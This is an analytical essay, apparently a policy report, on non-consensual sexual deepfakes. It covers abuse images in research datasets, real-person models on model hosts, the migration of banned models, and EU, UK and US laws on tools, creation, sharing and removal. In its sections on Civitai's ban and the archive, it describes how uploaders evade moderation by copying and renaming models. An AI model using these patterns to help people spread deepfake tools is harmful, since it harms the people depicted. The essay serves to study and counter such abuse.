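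The Canadian Centre for Child Protection made a similar discovery in 2025 in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity-detection software. According to the centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected images of child abuse or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the authorities or child-protection groups had already identified. The centre didn't search for abuse images that were new to it, so the true number could well be higher.

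That is only about one image in a thousand, but more than 250 academic works had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Many of the researchers behind these works were presumably trying to protect people from unwanted sexual images.

*Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 computer-science papers that used real nude images. None discussed whether the people pictured had consented. Almost two-thirds of the papers created a new dataset, and a fifth of those gave no source for it. Others named sources such as Reddit and 4chan, where people often post intimate images without consent. Some researchers had deliberately collected abusive material.

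Outside universities, footage made under coercion can become especially popular as training data, as a 2020 Vice investigation shows. A Czech company whose staff the police had charged with trafficking and rape published thousands of videos, each with a standard set of photographs. People building image generators were drawn to the pictures because they were so uniform. One woman who said the company had coerced her told Vice that the reuse felt "like my freedom is being taken away".

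The developer who spoke to Vice said part of him felt that "if it's been published online it's open source and fair game", though he was torn about it. He also explained that screening fails because excluding the company's name from an image search removed many of its pictures, but not all.

### Why a withdrawn dataset stays in use

A host can stop new downloads of a dataset but can't delete the copies that people already have. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a collection and 95% of them delete it on request. Fifty copies remain, and anyone who has one can publish it again.

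The Canadian centre sent a removal notice to the site that had offered NudeNet since June 2019. The images the centre had identified are no longer available there, but copies downloaded over the previous six years are still on other people's computers.

Researchers also build new datasets from old ones. The makers of Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures, withdrew it in 2020 after press coverage of Prabhu and Birhane's work. Two smaller collections derived from it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, remain standard material for teaching and testing.

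Withdrawal has even less effect on models. When the Canadian centre checked 50 of the works connected with NudeNet, it found that 13 used the pictures and 29 relied on the classifier. A research group can use the classifier without having the pictures, so deleting them changes nothing for that group. To remove the pictures' influence, a developer would normally have to retrain the model without them.

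Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove its images from papers that have already published them. More than half of the papers that Cintaqia and colleagues reviewed included nude pictures as examples, some with uncensored faces.

### Who would keep which records

| Measure | Who would carry it out | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent record | Whoever films people or collects their pictures | Show what each person agreed to | Hard to create afterwards for anonymous scraped pictures |
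| Documentation | Dataset makers, with checks by ethics boards and publishers | Tell users where the pictures came from | Makers may not know, or may lie |
| Gated access | The institution that holds the data | Limit copying and record who has a copy | One user can leak everything |
| Withdrawal | The maker and every host | Stop new downloads | Leaves existing copies and models |
| Hash screening | Makers and hosts, with child-protection groups | Find copies of known abuse images | Misses images that nobody has listed |
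| Tracking of derived copies and models | Hosts and developers | Show what else to withdraw | Depends on honest declarations |

These measures work better together. Someone can leave a dataset only if a record connects her with her pictures, and the institution can pass on her request only if it knows who has copies.

Cintaqia and colleagues propose a data trust, an institution that would hold nude and sexual images from people who had agreed to their use in research. Participants would help govern it, and consent would be ongoing rather than given once. The records could connect a performer's face with her legal name, so the trust could store names separately and give researchers only a code for each person.

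A trust could also carry out the tests of detectors on staged sexual images that researchers have suggested.

Medeiros and colleagues share the full set of forum posts they collected only with academics who ask, because publishing it would create a directory of illicit tools and could endanger the people whom forum users had targeted.

Hash screening suits child abuse images best, but it could also work for some adult material. For example, the women who now own the rights to the GirlsDoPorn videos could have perceptual hashes made of every video, and dataset makers could then exclude matching stills.

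Tracking derived models would require far better records than developers keep now. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosts for image generators and adapters whose descriptions advertised something that at least one host prohibits or restricts, such as sexual content or the likeness of a real person. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. About 92% named the general model they were built on, but only 26 listed their training datasets in the field provided for them.

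The difference probably arises because an adapter works only with a compatible general model, so users need to know which model that is, but not whose pictures the maker used. Hosts could require uploaders to state whose pictures were used, though an uploader could easily give a false answer.

Some makers disclose their sources. Wang and colleagues found 16 models of particular online creators. The models' descriptions stated that the training pictures came from social media, in one case from four of the woman's own accounts. Such a description is valuable to a victim or an investigator, but a maker who expects trouble can leave it out.

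Some model makers also track copies of their own work. Four developers put a long string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases in the descriptions of 12 models so that they could find unauthorised copies with a search engine. They hoped this would deter people from re-uploading the models.

Ethics boards and publishers could enforce much of this in universities. The Canadian centre wants boards to ask where training data comes from, and a position paper with the same title as Cintaqia and colleagues' review calls on publishing venues to act. These bodies have influence over researchers, who need approval and publication, but not over an anonymous person who collects pictures for a sexual face-swap.

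### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

Hosts of models could also ask for consent. Civitai, a site where users share image generators and adapters, removed its models of real people in May 2025. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted about 34,400 models tagged "celebrity" on the site and found that people had downloaded them 14.9 million times by the end of 2024.

This is an average of about 430 downloads per model, but the 100 most popular models accounted for almost a tenth of all downloads. Nobody knows how many downloads led to sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", although the site's rules gave them a reason to avoid explicit tags. In a closer examination of 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and another host, 96% depicted women. At least one person with a "celebrity" tag had fewer than 10,000 Instagram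 followers.

A separate survey, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), reports a similar total of 33,804 adapters of real people among 221,304 items on Civitai, or about 15%.

At the time, Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its pages but didn't clearly prohibit models of them. An uploader could follow the rules by showing only harmless examples, even if users wanted the model for something else. Hugging Face, a general host of AI models and datasets, prohibited content that people hadn't consented to, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of real people there, none with any mention of consent.

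One proposal is that hosts require evidence of consent before accepting a model of a person. A film-maker could then upload a model of an actor with the actor's written permission, which a complete ban on models of real people wouldn't allow. The host would have to check that the permission was genuine, which is expensive for a site with thousands of uploads, and it might still accept a forgery. But the rule would put the work on the uploader and the host, whereas a complaints system depends on the person depicted finding the model first.

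Hosts could also act against the most active uploaders. Of the 2,804 accounts that had shared a celebrity model on Civitai, one had uploaded 975 such models. Almost half of the accounts had uploaded only one, so banning a few accounts would reduce the supply without ending it.

### What changed after Civitai's ban

Civitai tightened its general content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, somebody copied many of its models to an archive site. According to Wang and colleagues' figures, about half of all the prohibited or restricted models dated April 2025 across the eight hosts were copies added to the archive that day.

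New uploads to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weak evidence of how the ban on depicting real people, which came later in the spring, affected uploads, because only 935 of the 23,947 models in the study were of real people. The researchers found models by searching the sites, so their counts probably leave out models Civitai had already deleted.

The paper reports that about 12% of models remained available through the archive after a ban on the original host. That would be about 2,900 models if the percentage is a share of all those found, or about 1,000 if it is a share of only those on the archive. The paper is inconsistent about which total it uses.

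The archive is vulnerable because many of its links led to files that just 424 accounts had uploaded to another host. About 80% of the collections holding these files had no description or an empty one, so a moderator searching for suspicious words would miss them. Hosts could instead compare exact hashes of the files, which stay the same even when an uploader renames them.

The May ban on models of real people followed new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Kamachee and colleagues cite reports by 404 Media that the ban was a "major blow" to the makers of sexual deepfakes, but that users organised to save more than 5,000 of the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face was slow to respond, and some of the models remained available for nearly five months.

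The 5,000 models were only about 15% of the real-person models that researchers had counted on Civitai, so Qiwei and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the models "simply migrated". Others may have survived on the archive, in private groups or on the computers of people who had downloaded them, but a newcomer would have had more trouble finding them.

Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models, adapters and similar resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, and they suggest that sharing may have moved there from Civitai. Their data begins on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't tell whether mentions were already as high in the spring.

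There is better evidence of displacement after the closure of MrDeepFakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured weekly activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They had to estimate how much sexual deepfake material people would have posted there if nothing had happened. For this they used a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other sections of the same site:

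effect in week t = Y_t − (w₁X₁,t + w₂X₂,t + … + w_nX_n,t)

Here Y_t is the number of posts in the deepfake section, and each X is the number in another section. The researchers chose the weights w so that the weighted sum followed Y_t closely before the closure. If Y_t later rises above the sum, something has probably affected deepfakes in particular.

Posts and requests rose above the estimate on all three sites, but on one the increase began before the closure, so the closure can't have caused all of that site's increase.

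The timing makes it hard to assign causes. Within about a month, Civitai tightened its rules, the US House of Representatives passed a bill on intimate images, MrDeepFakes closed and Civitai banned models of real people. Any of these could have sent people to other sites. None of the studies measured the total number of sexual images people made, which could have fallen even as activity rose in the places researchers were watching.

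### Compliant companies and independent developers

Ding and Suresh argue that technical rules for AI companies miss many of the people who make tools for NCII. The NIST report they reviewed recommends blocking certain words in prompts and having testers try to get a model to produce prohibited images. A nudifying tool may need only a photograph, so there are no words to block. Testing is also pointless if the developer built the tool to make such images.

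They also criticise the focus on labelling synthetic images. Makers of sexual deepfakes often label them as fake already, and the person depicted suffers anyway.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology involved in AI-generated sexual images made without consent, from training datasets and model hosts to search engines and payment companies. It argues that separate measures against single images, models or apps leave the rest of the system in place.

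Independent developers and reputable institutions aren't entirely separate, though. Qiwei and colleagues note that software shared on MrDeepFakes cited 43 academic papers. Many independent tools reuse code that research groups published openly, so a laboratory's decision about what to release can affect people who would never follow its rules.

Kamachee and colleagues argue, by contrast, that developers' and hosts' choices strongly affect misuse. Their main example is Stability AI's image generator. The first version, released in August 2022, was trained on web images that included a lot of sexual material. The company filtered such material out for the second version, released that November. On Civitai, the researchers later found 37,075 sexual models built on the first version and 186 built on the second, a 199-fold difference.

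Much of this difference arose because people built far fewer models of any kind on the second version. The researchers also give the ratio of sexual to non-sexual models, which was 0.49 for the first version and 0.20 for the second. These ratios imply about 75,700 non-sexual models for the first version and 930 for the second. The sexual share of all models also fell, from 33% to 17%.

Halving the share is still a substantial effect, and the filter may be one reason people avoided the second version altogether. But those who wanted sexual images could keep using the first version, which they already had. The comparison shows that filtering can make a particular model less useful for abuse, but not that it reduced total abuse. It also concerns sexual images in general, perhaps few of which depict real people.

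Training data limits what a tool can do. For example, according to a study that Ding and Suresh cite, an undressing app from 2019 couldn't process pictures of men because its developer had trained it only on women.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards can still be useful once an unsafe model is available. They draw a comparison with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated works from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is loose because sexual deepfakes aren't a cheaper substitute for a legal product. But many perpetrators are teenagers acting on impulse, and an extra obstacle may stop some of them.

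A change at one nudifying service gives some support to this view. In October 2025 the company gave itself the right to cancel credits users earned by recruiting others. Mentions of the service then fell sharply on the Reddit forums that Medeiros and colleagues studied, although some users moved to competitors.

Both sides are probably right about different tools. Adapters depend heavily on hosts, because most users would rather download one than make one. A per-person face-swapping model depends on them much less, since its maker can train it at home with software that has circulated for years. Large companies also matter, because Grok alone accounted for 13% of model mentions on 4chan, and xAI can change what Grok does at any time.

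Video generators are newer, and their developers can still make better choices before each release. Kamachee and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten popular video generators that anyone can download. Four mentioned filtering the training data, each in less than a paragraph, and none described testing whether users could restore sexual capabilities by further training. One of those four developers had nevertheless released the generator with the largest share of sexual models on Civitai and its archive. The researchers asked all ten developers for more information and received one brief reply.

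## What the law controls

AI developers can ignore questions from researchers, but not from a regulator that can fine them. Laws now apply to five steps of a sexual face-swap: collecting the pictures, supplying the software, making the image, sharing it and removing it. Lawmakers began with sharing and have since been moving to the earlier steps. Bailie (2026) compared these laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* and found that a range of countries punish distribution, while a smaller but growing number also punish creation.

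### Collecting the pictures

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a photograph of a recognisable person as personal data. Anyone who collects it needs a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and the person in it can ask for a copy or for its deletion. The biggest gap is an exemption for purely personal or household activity. This exemption probably covers a man who saves a colleague's holiday photographs on his own computer, at least until he shares them. The EU's highest court decided in 2003 that publishing personal details on an open website isn't a household activity. Someone who posts a faceset on a public forum is therefore less likely to be exempt, but a regulator would still have to identify them.

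Biometric rules are stricter but narrower. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about a face only when somebody processes it to identify a particular person. A face-swapping model uses an identity embedding to draw a face rather than identify someone, so it is unclear whether that protection applies. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies and private individuals to get written consent before collecting a scan of somebody's face geometry. An embedding may count as such a scan, but the Act excludes photographs, so it doesn't control the collection of source footage.

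The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or security cameras. The amended text, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't cover the two kinds of collection that matter most for face-swaps. The maker of a faceset targets one person's face. An image generator's training data may come from untargeted scraping, but it isn't a database for recognising people. The ban is more likely to stop a company that scrapes pornography to identify performers. To enforce it, a regulator would have to show how the company filled its database, so this is one of the few rules here that depend on proof of origin.

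The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most scraped material, but not the names of the people pictured. A woman could learn from a summary that a developer had used a particular photo-sharing site, but not whether it had used her photographs.

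The duty to publish a summary of training data covers only models that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", which excludes a model that only swaps faces. Someone who makes an adapter on a home computer doesn't normally have to publish a summary either, because the extra training is far too small to make them the provider of a new general-purpose model. No summary would list a photograph that a user supplied for a single-image swap.

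### The EU's ban on tools

The EU went further with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. Its ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate material took effect on 2 December, as the European Commission confirmed. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activities. It doesn't apply if the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the generation or manipulation. Posting a picture publicly therefore doesn't give this consent, and neither does a performer's old contract unless it specifically covered this use.

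A provider breaks the rule by supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the rule if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system, requires no significant technical modification, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. This second condition extends the rule to chatbots and general image generators. A developer with adequate safeguards doesn't break the ban just because one user gets round them. The final text is therefore more lenient than the provisional deal in May as described by Euronews (2026), which said developers would be directly responsible if their systems were used to create such images.

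The regulation's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, and filtering its output. A system intended for sexual images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. To show that the woman in an uploaded photograph had agreed, a website could require her to confirm in person, but a box for the customer to tick would hardly be reliable.

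Open-source software isn't exempt, but the Act defines supply as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A hobbyist who publishes code non-commercially may therefore fall outside the ban. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), someone who removes the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the modified version as a new system. That protects the original developer, but it requires the authorities to find whoever made the change.

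The ban also prohibits "deployers" from using a system for this purpose, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Someone who makes a face-swap of a classmate at home therefore doesn't seem to break this rule, which leaves the case to national criminal law. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* described the ban more broadly, reporting from the provisional agreement that it would bar users from creating such content.

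The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*). A nudifying service with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which may not deter it if it expects to avoid paying.

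National market-surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. Germany's is the Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. But the Commission supervises AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, so it would probably handle a case about Grok on X. The week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Belgian parliament hadn't set a date to vote on the necessary law.

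EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, calls the ban rushed in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) and objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

A separate labelling duty has also applied to older systems since 2 December. Providers of generative AI that was on the EU market before August must mark its output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. The mark doesn't have to show whose pictures went into the result.

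### Does the ban cover a face-swap?

Lawmakers wrote the ban with nudifying in mind, and one paragraph fits face-swaps badly. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a system doesn't count as manipulating material if its edits don't expose more of the body or change the kind of sexual activity shown. A face-swap usually meets both conditions, because the destination footage was already explicit and only the face has changed. Recital 14 also describes the ban as limited to cases where someone uses AI to increase nudity or explicitness.

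A company that sells a face-swapping tool could argue that this paragraph exempts it, and no court has had time to decide the question. The best reply is that the ban covers systems that "generate or manipulate", while the exception applies only to manipulation. Before the swap there was no sexual video of the person depicted, and afterwards there is one, so the tool has generated it. The permitted edits listed in the recitals, such as adding a heading or changing the background, are also very different from replacing a person. The reply seems stronger to me, because a ban on sexual deepfakes would make little sense if it left out face-swaps, the original kind.

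### Tools in England and Wales

From 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for creating such images or "facilitating" their creation. The maximum sentence is three years. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which almost certainly includes an adapter.

The offence might even cover a faceset. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that someone was supplying it for making sexual deepfakes. Sharing the same thousand pictures of an actress could be lawful on a fan site and criminal on a forum for sexual deepfakes. If courts accept this reading, the offence would be a rare control on ordinary source footage, though it would apply only once someone shared the footage.

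A supplier has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. A host isn't liable for a user's upload if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. Neither the English offence nor the EU ban requires proof of where a picture came from, because both concern what a tool is for or what it can do.

### Making the image

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult, meaning an image that appears to be a photograph or film of the person in an intimate state but isn't one, or isn't only one. The offence took effect in England and Wales on 6 February 2026. Prosecutors must prove that the accused made the image intentionally, that the person didn't consent, and that the accused didn't reasonably believe the person did. They don't have to prove a motive or any plan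 to share the image.

The English offence covers face-swaps better than the EU ban does. The English law also exempts edits that reveal nothing new, but only if the original was a photograph or film of the same person. The destination footage in a face-swap shows somebody else, so the exemption doesn't protect someone who puts a new face into it.

Asking for an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it and wherever the person asked may be. A public post addressed to nobody in particular counts as a request, and so does accepting an offer. A buyer in London who commissions a swap from a seller abroad therefore commits an offence, although the English police may never be able to arrest the seller.

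Time limits matter because many victims find out late. Minor offences in England normally have a six-month limit. For these two offences, prosecutors have up to three years from the offence, provided they act within six months of having enough evidence.

Other countries treat creation quite differently. The sentences outside England in this table come from Bailie.

| Jurisdiction | Maximum for creating an image | Related offences |
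|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Six months at present | Requesting one: the same |
| South Korea | Seven years | Possessing, buying, saving or watching one: three years |
| Australia, federal law | No separate offence | Transmitting one: six years, or seven if the offender also created or altered it |
| Victoria | Three years | Distributing one: three years |
| New South Wales | Three years | Threatening to create one: also an offence |
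| South Australia | Two years | Distributing one: two years |

Among these jurisdictions, Bailie's summary mentions punishment for watching only in South Korea. Punishing viewers holds them responsible too, but it could discourage them from reporting what they have seen. Australia's federal law applies only when material is transmitted, so making a swap and keeping it is an offence only where state law makes it one.

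As described, none of these offences requires the prosecutor to identify the interview or film the face came from. In England, the prosecutor must prove that the image isn't simply a genuine photograph, and finding the original video would be excellent evidence of that. Records of origin can also help prove who made the image. A faceset on a suspect's computer may link him to the image even if nobody knows where he got each picture.

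### Sharing and removal

Sharing offences usually apply whether or not the image is real. The English offence, in the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, covers a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, so a prosecutor doesn't need to determine whether it is a deepfake.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has made it a US federal crime since 19 May 2025 to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, whether authentic or synthetic, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*. The maximum sentence for images of adults is two years in prison. The Act doesn't criminalize making an image without publishing or threatening to publish it, though Texas and Florida have laws against creation. Prosecutors have to show that the image depicts an identifiable person, but they don't have to show which footage its maker used.

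Platforms had another year to prepare, until 19 May 2026. They must now let people report intimate images, and remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty covers websites, apps and services that provide a forum for users' content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The civil penalty is up to $53,088 per violation. A different video with the same face isn't a duplicate, so the person depicted has to find and report it separately.

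The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them. It has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudifying tools. In the letters, the FTC objects that the companies lack a removal process, but says it has made no "formal determination" that anyone has broken the law. As far as this Act is concerned, a nudifying company could answer the FTC's complaint by adding a removal form and continue to sell its tool.

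Britain adopted the same deadline in the Crime and Policing Act and added a duty to prevent re-uploads, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a power for courts to order convicted offenders to delete images. Ministers also want platforms to treat the creation and requesting offences as priorities under the Online Safety Act, according to Hanson and Levitt's *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). This would oblige platforms to look for the problem before a victim complains.

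EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing this material, and its strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. Shultz and colleagues argue that most of the harm is on small sites, often outside the EU. When they searched for the names of members of the European Parliament, 26 names still returned results from domains that were no longer online. They recommend that search engines automatically remove every result for a domain once the authorities seize it. EU countries have until June 2027 to meet minimum standards for criminal laws against sharing sexual deepfakes.

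### What the performer can do

Nearly all these laws protect an "identifiable" person, and a face-swap removes the feature that usually identifies a performer. But a person can be legally identifiable without her face. Under the GDPR definition, which Tech Policy Press reports the EU ban would follow, a name, a location or another distinguishing characteristic can be enough. The US Act gives a birthmark as an example. So a performer with a recognisable tattoo may qualify, but one without distinctive marks may not, even if she can prove from the original video that the body is hers. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate, told Tech Policy Press that the requirement sets a "significantly higher threshold" for victims.

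Even an identifiable performer faces other obstacles. The EU exception for edits that don't increase exposure applies to her, since she was already undressed in the original. The US criminal offence excludes what someone voluntarily exposed in a commercial setting. This probably leaves most professionals unprotected, though it shouldn't exclude the GirlsDoPorn women, whose exposure wasn't voluntary. The US removal procedure is more promising because it depends on whether she consented to publication on the platform. But she has to sign the request and provide contact details, which is risky for someone who works under a stage name.

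Under English law, sharing a swapped film without the original performer's consent might be an offence against her, because the film may still "show" her even though it appears to show someone else. However, the law exempts films that the person shown previously agreed to have shared in public, so a court would have to decide whether the swapped version is still the same film.

A copyright claim does not depend on whether anyone in the video can be identified. The swapped video copies most of the original, so publishing it will usually infringe the copyright unless an exception such as parody applies. A US platform that receives a valid copyright notice normally removes the video to keep its protection from liability. An agent can send the notice, which may help keep a performer's legal name private.

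A copyright takedown notice has to come from the copyright owner or someone acting for the owner. Independent performers often own their videos, but those who worked for a studio usually signed the rights away. The studio may have closed or may not care. Copyright protects the recording, not the performer's dignity, so a studio could license the footage for a face-swap she would hate, unless her contract prevented it.

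The copyright owner must also identify the original work. The person depicted can usually succeed without knowing the source of the material, but a performer who relies on copyright needs to know it, and face-swapping tends to hide it. Footage matching could identify the source, but if the body came from a generator trained on thousands of performers, there may be no single original to name.

Denmark has proposed giving people new rights over their voices and images through copyright law. Bailie reports that people still debate whether copyright is the right place for them. Such rights would mainly help people whose faces or voices others imitate. If the face swapped into the footage belongs to nobody, as with some invented influencers, the performer in the original footage may be the only person with a claim.

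### Permission to test for child abuse material

Auditors can test a model using adults who have agreed to take part, since consent takes the test outside these offences. But in most countries it is a crime to make or possess images of child sexual abuse, even to test whether a model can produce them. An auditor can ask a child-protection group to compare a training dataset with hashes of known images, but that doesn't show what a finished model can generate.

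The EU ban makes an exception where national law recognises that someone acted with a legal right. Its recitals mention red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce output it shouldn't, but a laboratory in a country without such a defence still can't legally do this. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a product's release, but that exemption doesn't override criminal law.

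The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a generator of child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offences weren't yet in force in August 2026. The defences cover police work, the security services and the regulator Ofcom, as well as people who received a generator without asking for it or had no reason to suspect what it was. None of these clearly protects a company that tests its own model. In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to the bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to run such tests.

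Authorised testing would let a developer check a model before release instead of waiting for reports of abuse. But testers could produce illegal images, so any permission needs strict rules on who may see the images and when testers must delete them.

### Evidence of effect

The main study of whether any of this works is the one by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, who estimated how active the deepfake sections of three sites would have been if the US House of Representatives hadn't passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepFakes hadn't closed a week later. To check that a gap between the real and the estimated activity wasn't just chance, they repeated the calculation for each site's other sections as if the events had affected those instead, and compared the ratio

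R = average squared gap after the events / average squared gap before them

A large R means a section moved away from its estimate after the events. The probability that the deepfake section would have the largest R of N sections by chance is about 1/N.

| Site and section | Average weekly difference from the estimate | Rank of R | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 more posts | 1st of 27 | 3.7% |
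| Site B, "AI-generated" | 103 more posts | 1st of 51 | 2.0% |
| Site B, "Fakes" | 17 more posts | 23rd of 43 | 53.5% |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer posts | 8th of 48 | 16.7% |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts | 1st of 10 | 10% |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes. Most of these requests seemed to target private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

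The results are good evidence that sexual deepfakes didn't disappear, but weaker evidence about the law's effect, because the closure alone could have sent people to these sites. The increase on site A began in March, before either event, around the time of a British deadline for platforms to assess illegal content. Moving the starting date back to that deadline barely changed the estimated increase, but couldn't show which law, if any, caused it.

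AI image tools were also improving quickly in 2025, and the comparison with sections for ordinary pornography can't show how much deepfake activity would have grown for that reason alone. On site B, the "AI-generated" label may include pictures of people who don't exist. The "Fakes" label, which is for images altered to look like somebody else, showed no clear change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the Act's passage "caused" some of the increases, which is a stronger claim than their design can support.

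The paper compares the result with the effects of two 2018 US laws against online sex trafficking. Two large advertising sites closed around the time those laws passed, but within months adverts and visitors had increased on sites outside US jurisdiction. The parallel is plausible for public forums, whose users can move easily. It may be less relevant to large companies such as X, which have offices and revenue that regulators can reach.

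The data end in September 2025, eight months before US platforms had to remove images within 48 hours and more than a year before the EU banned the tools. The researchers found no evidence of removals on any of the three sites during the period studied. The audit by Shultz and colleagues also came before the EU ban. Repeating the search on the same sites in a year or two would give a rough indication of whether fewer politicians appear there.
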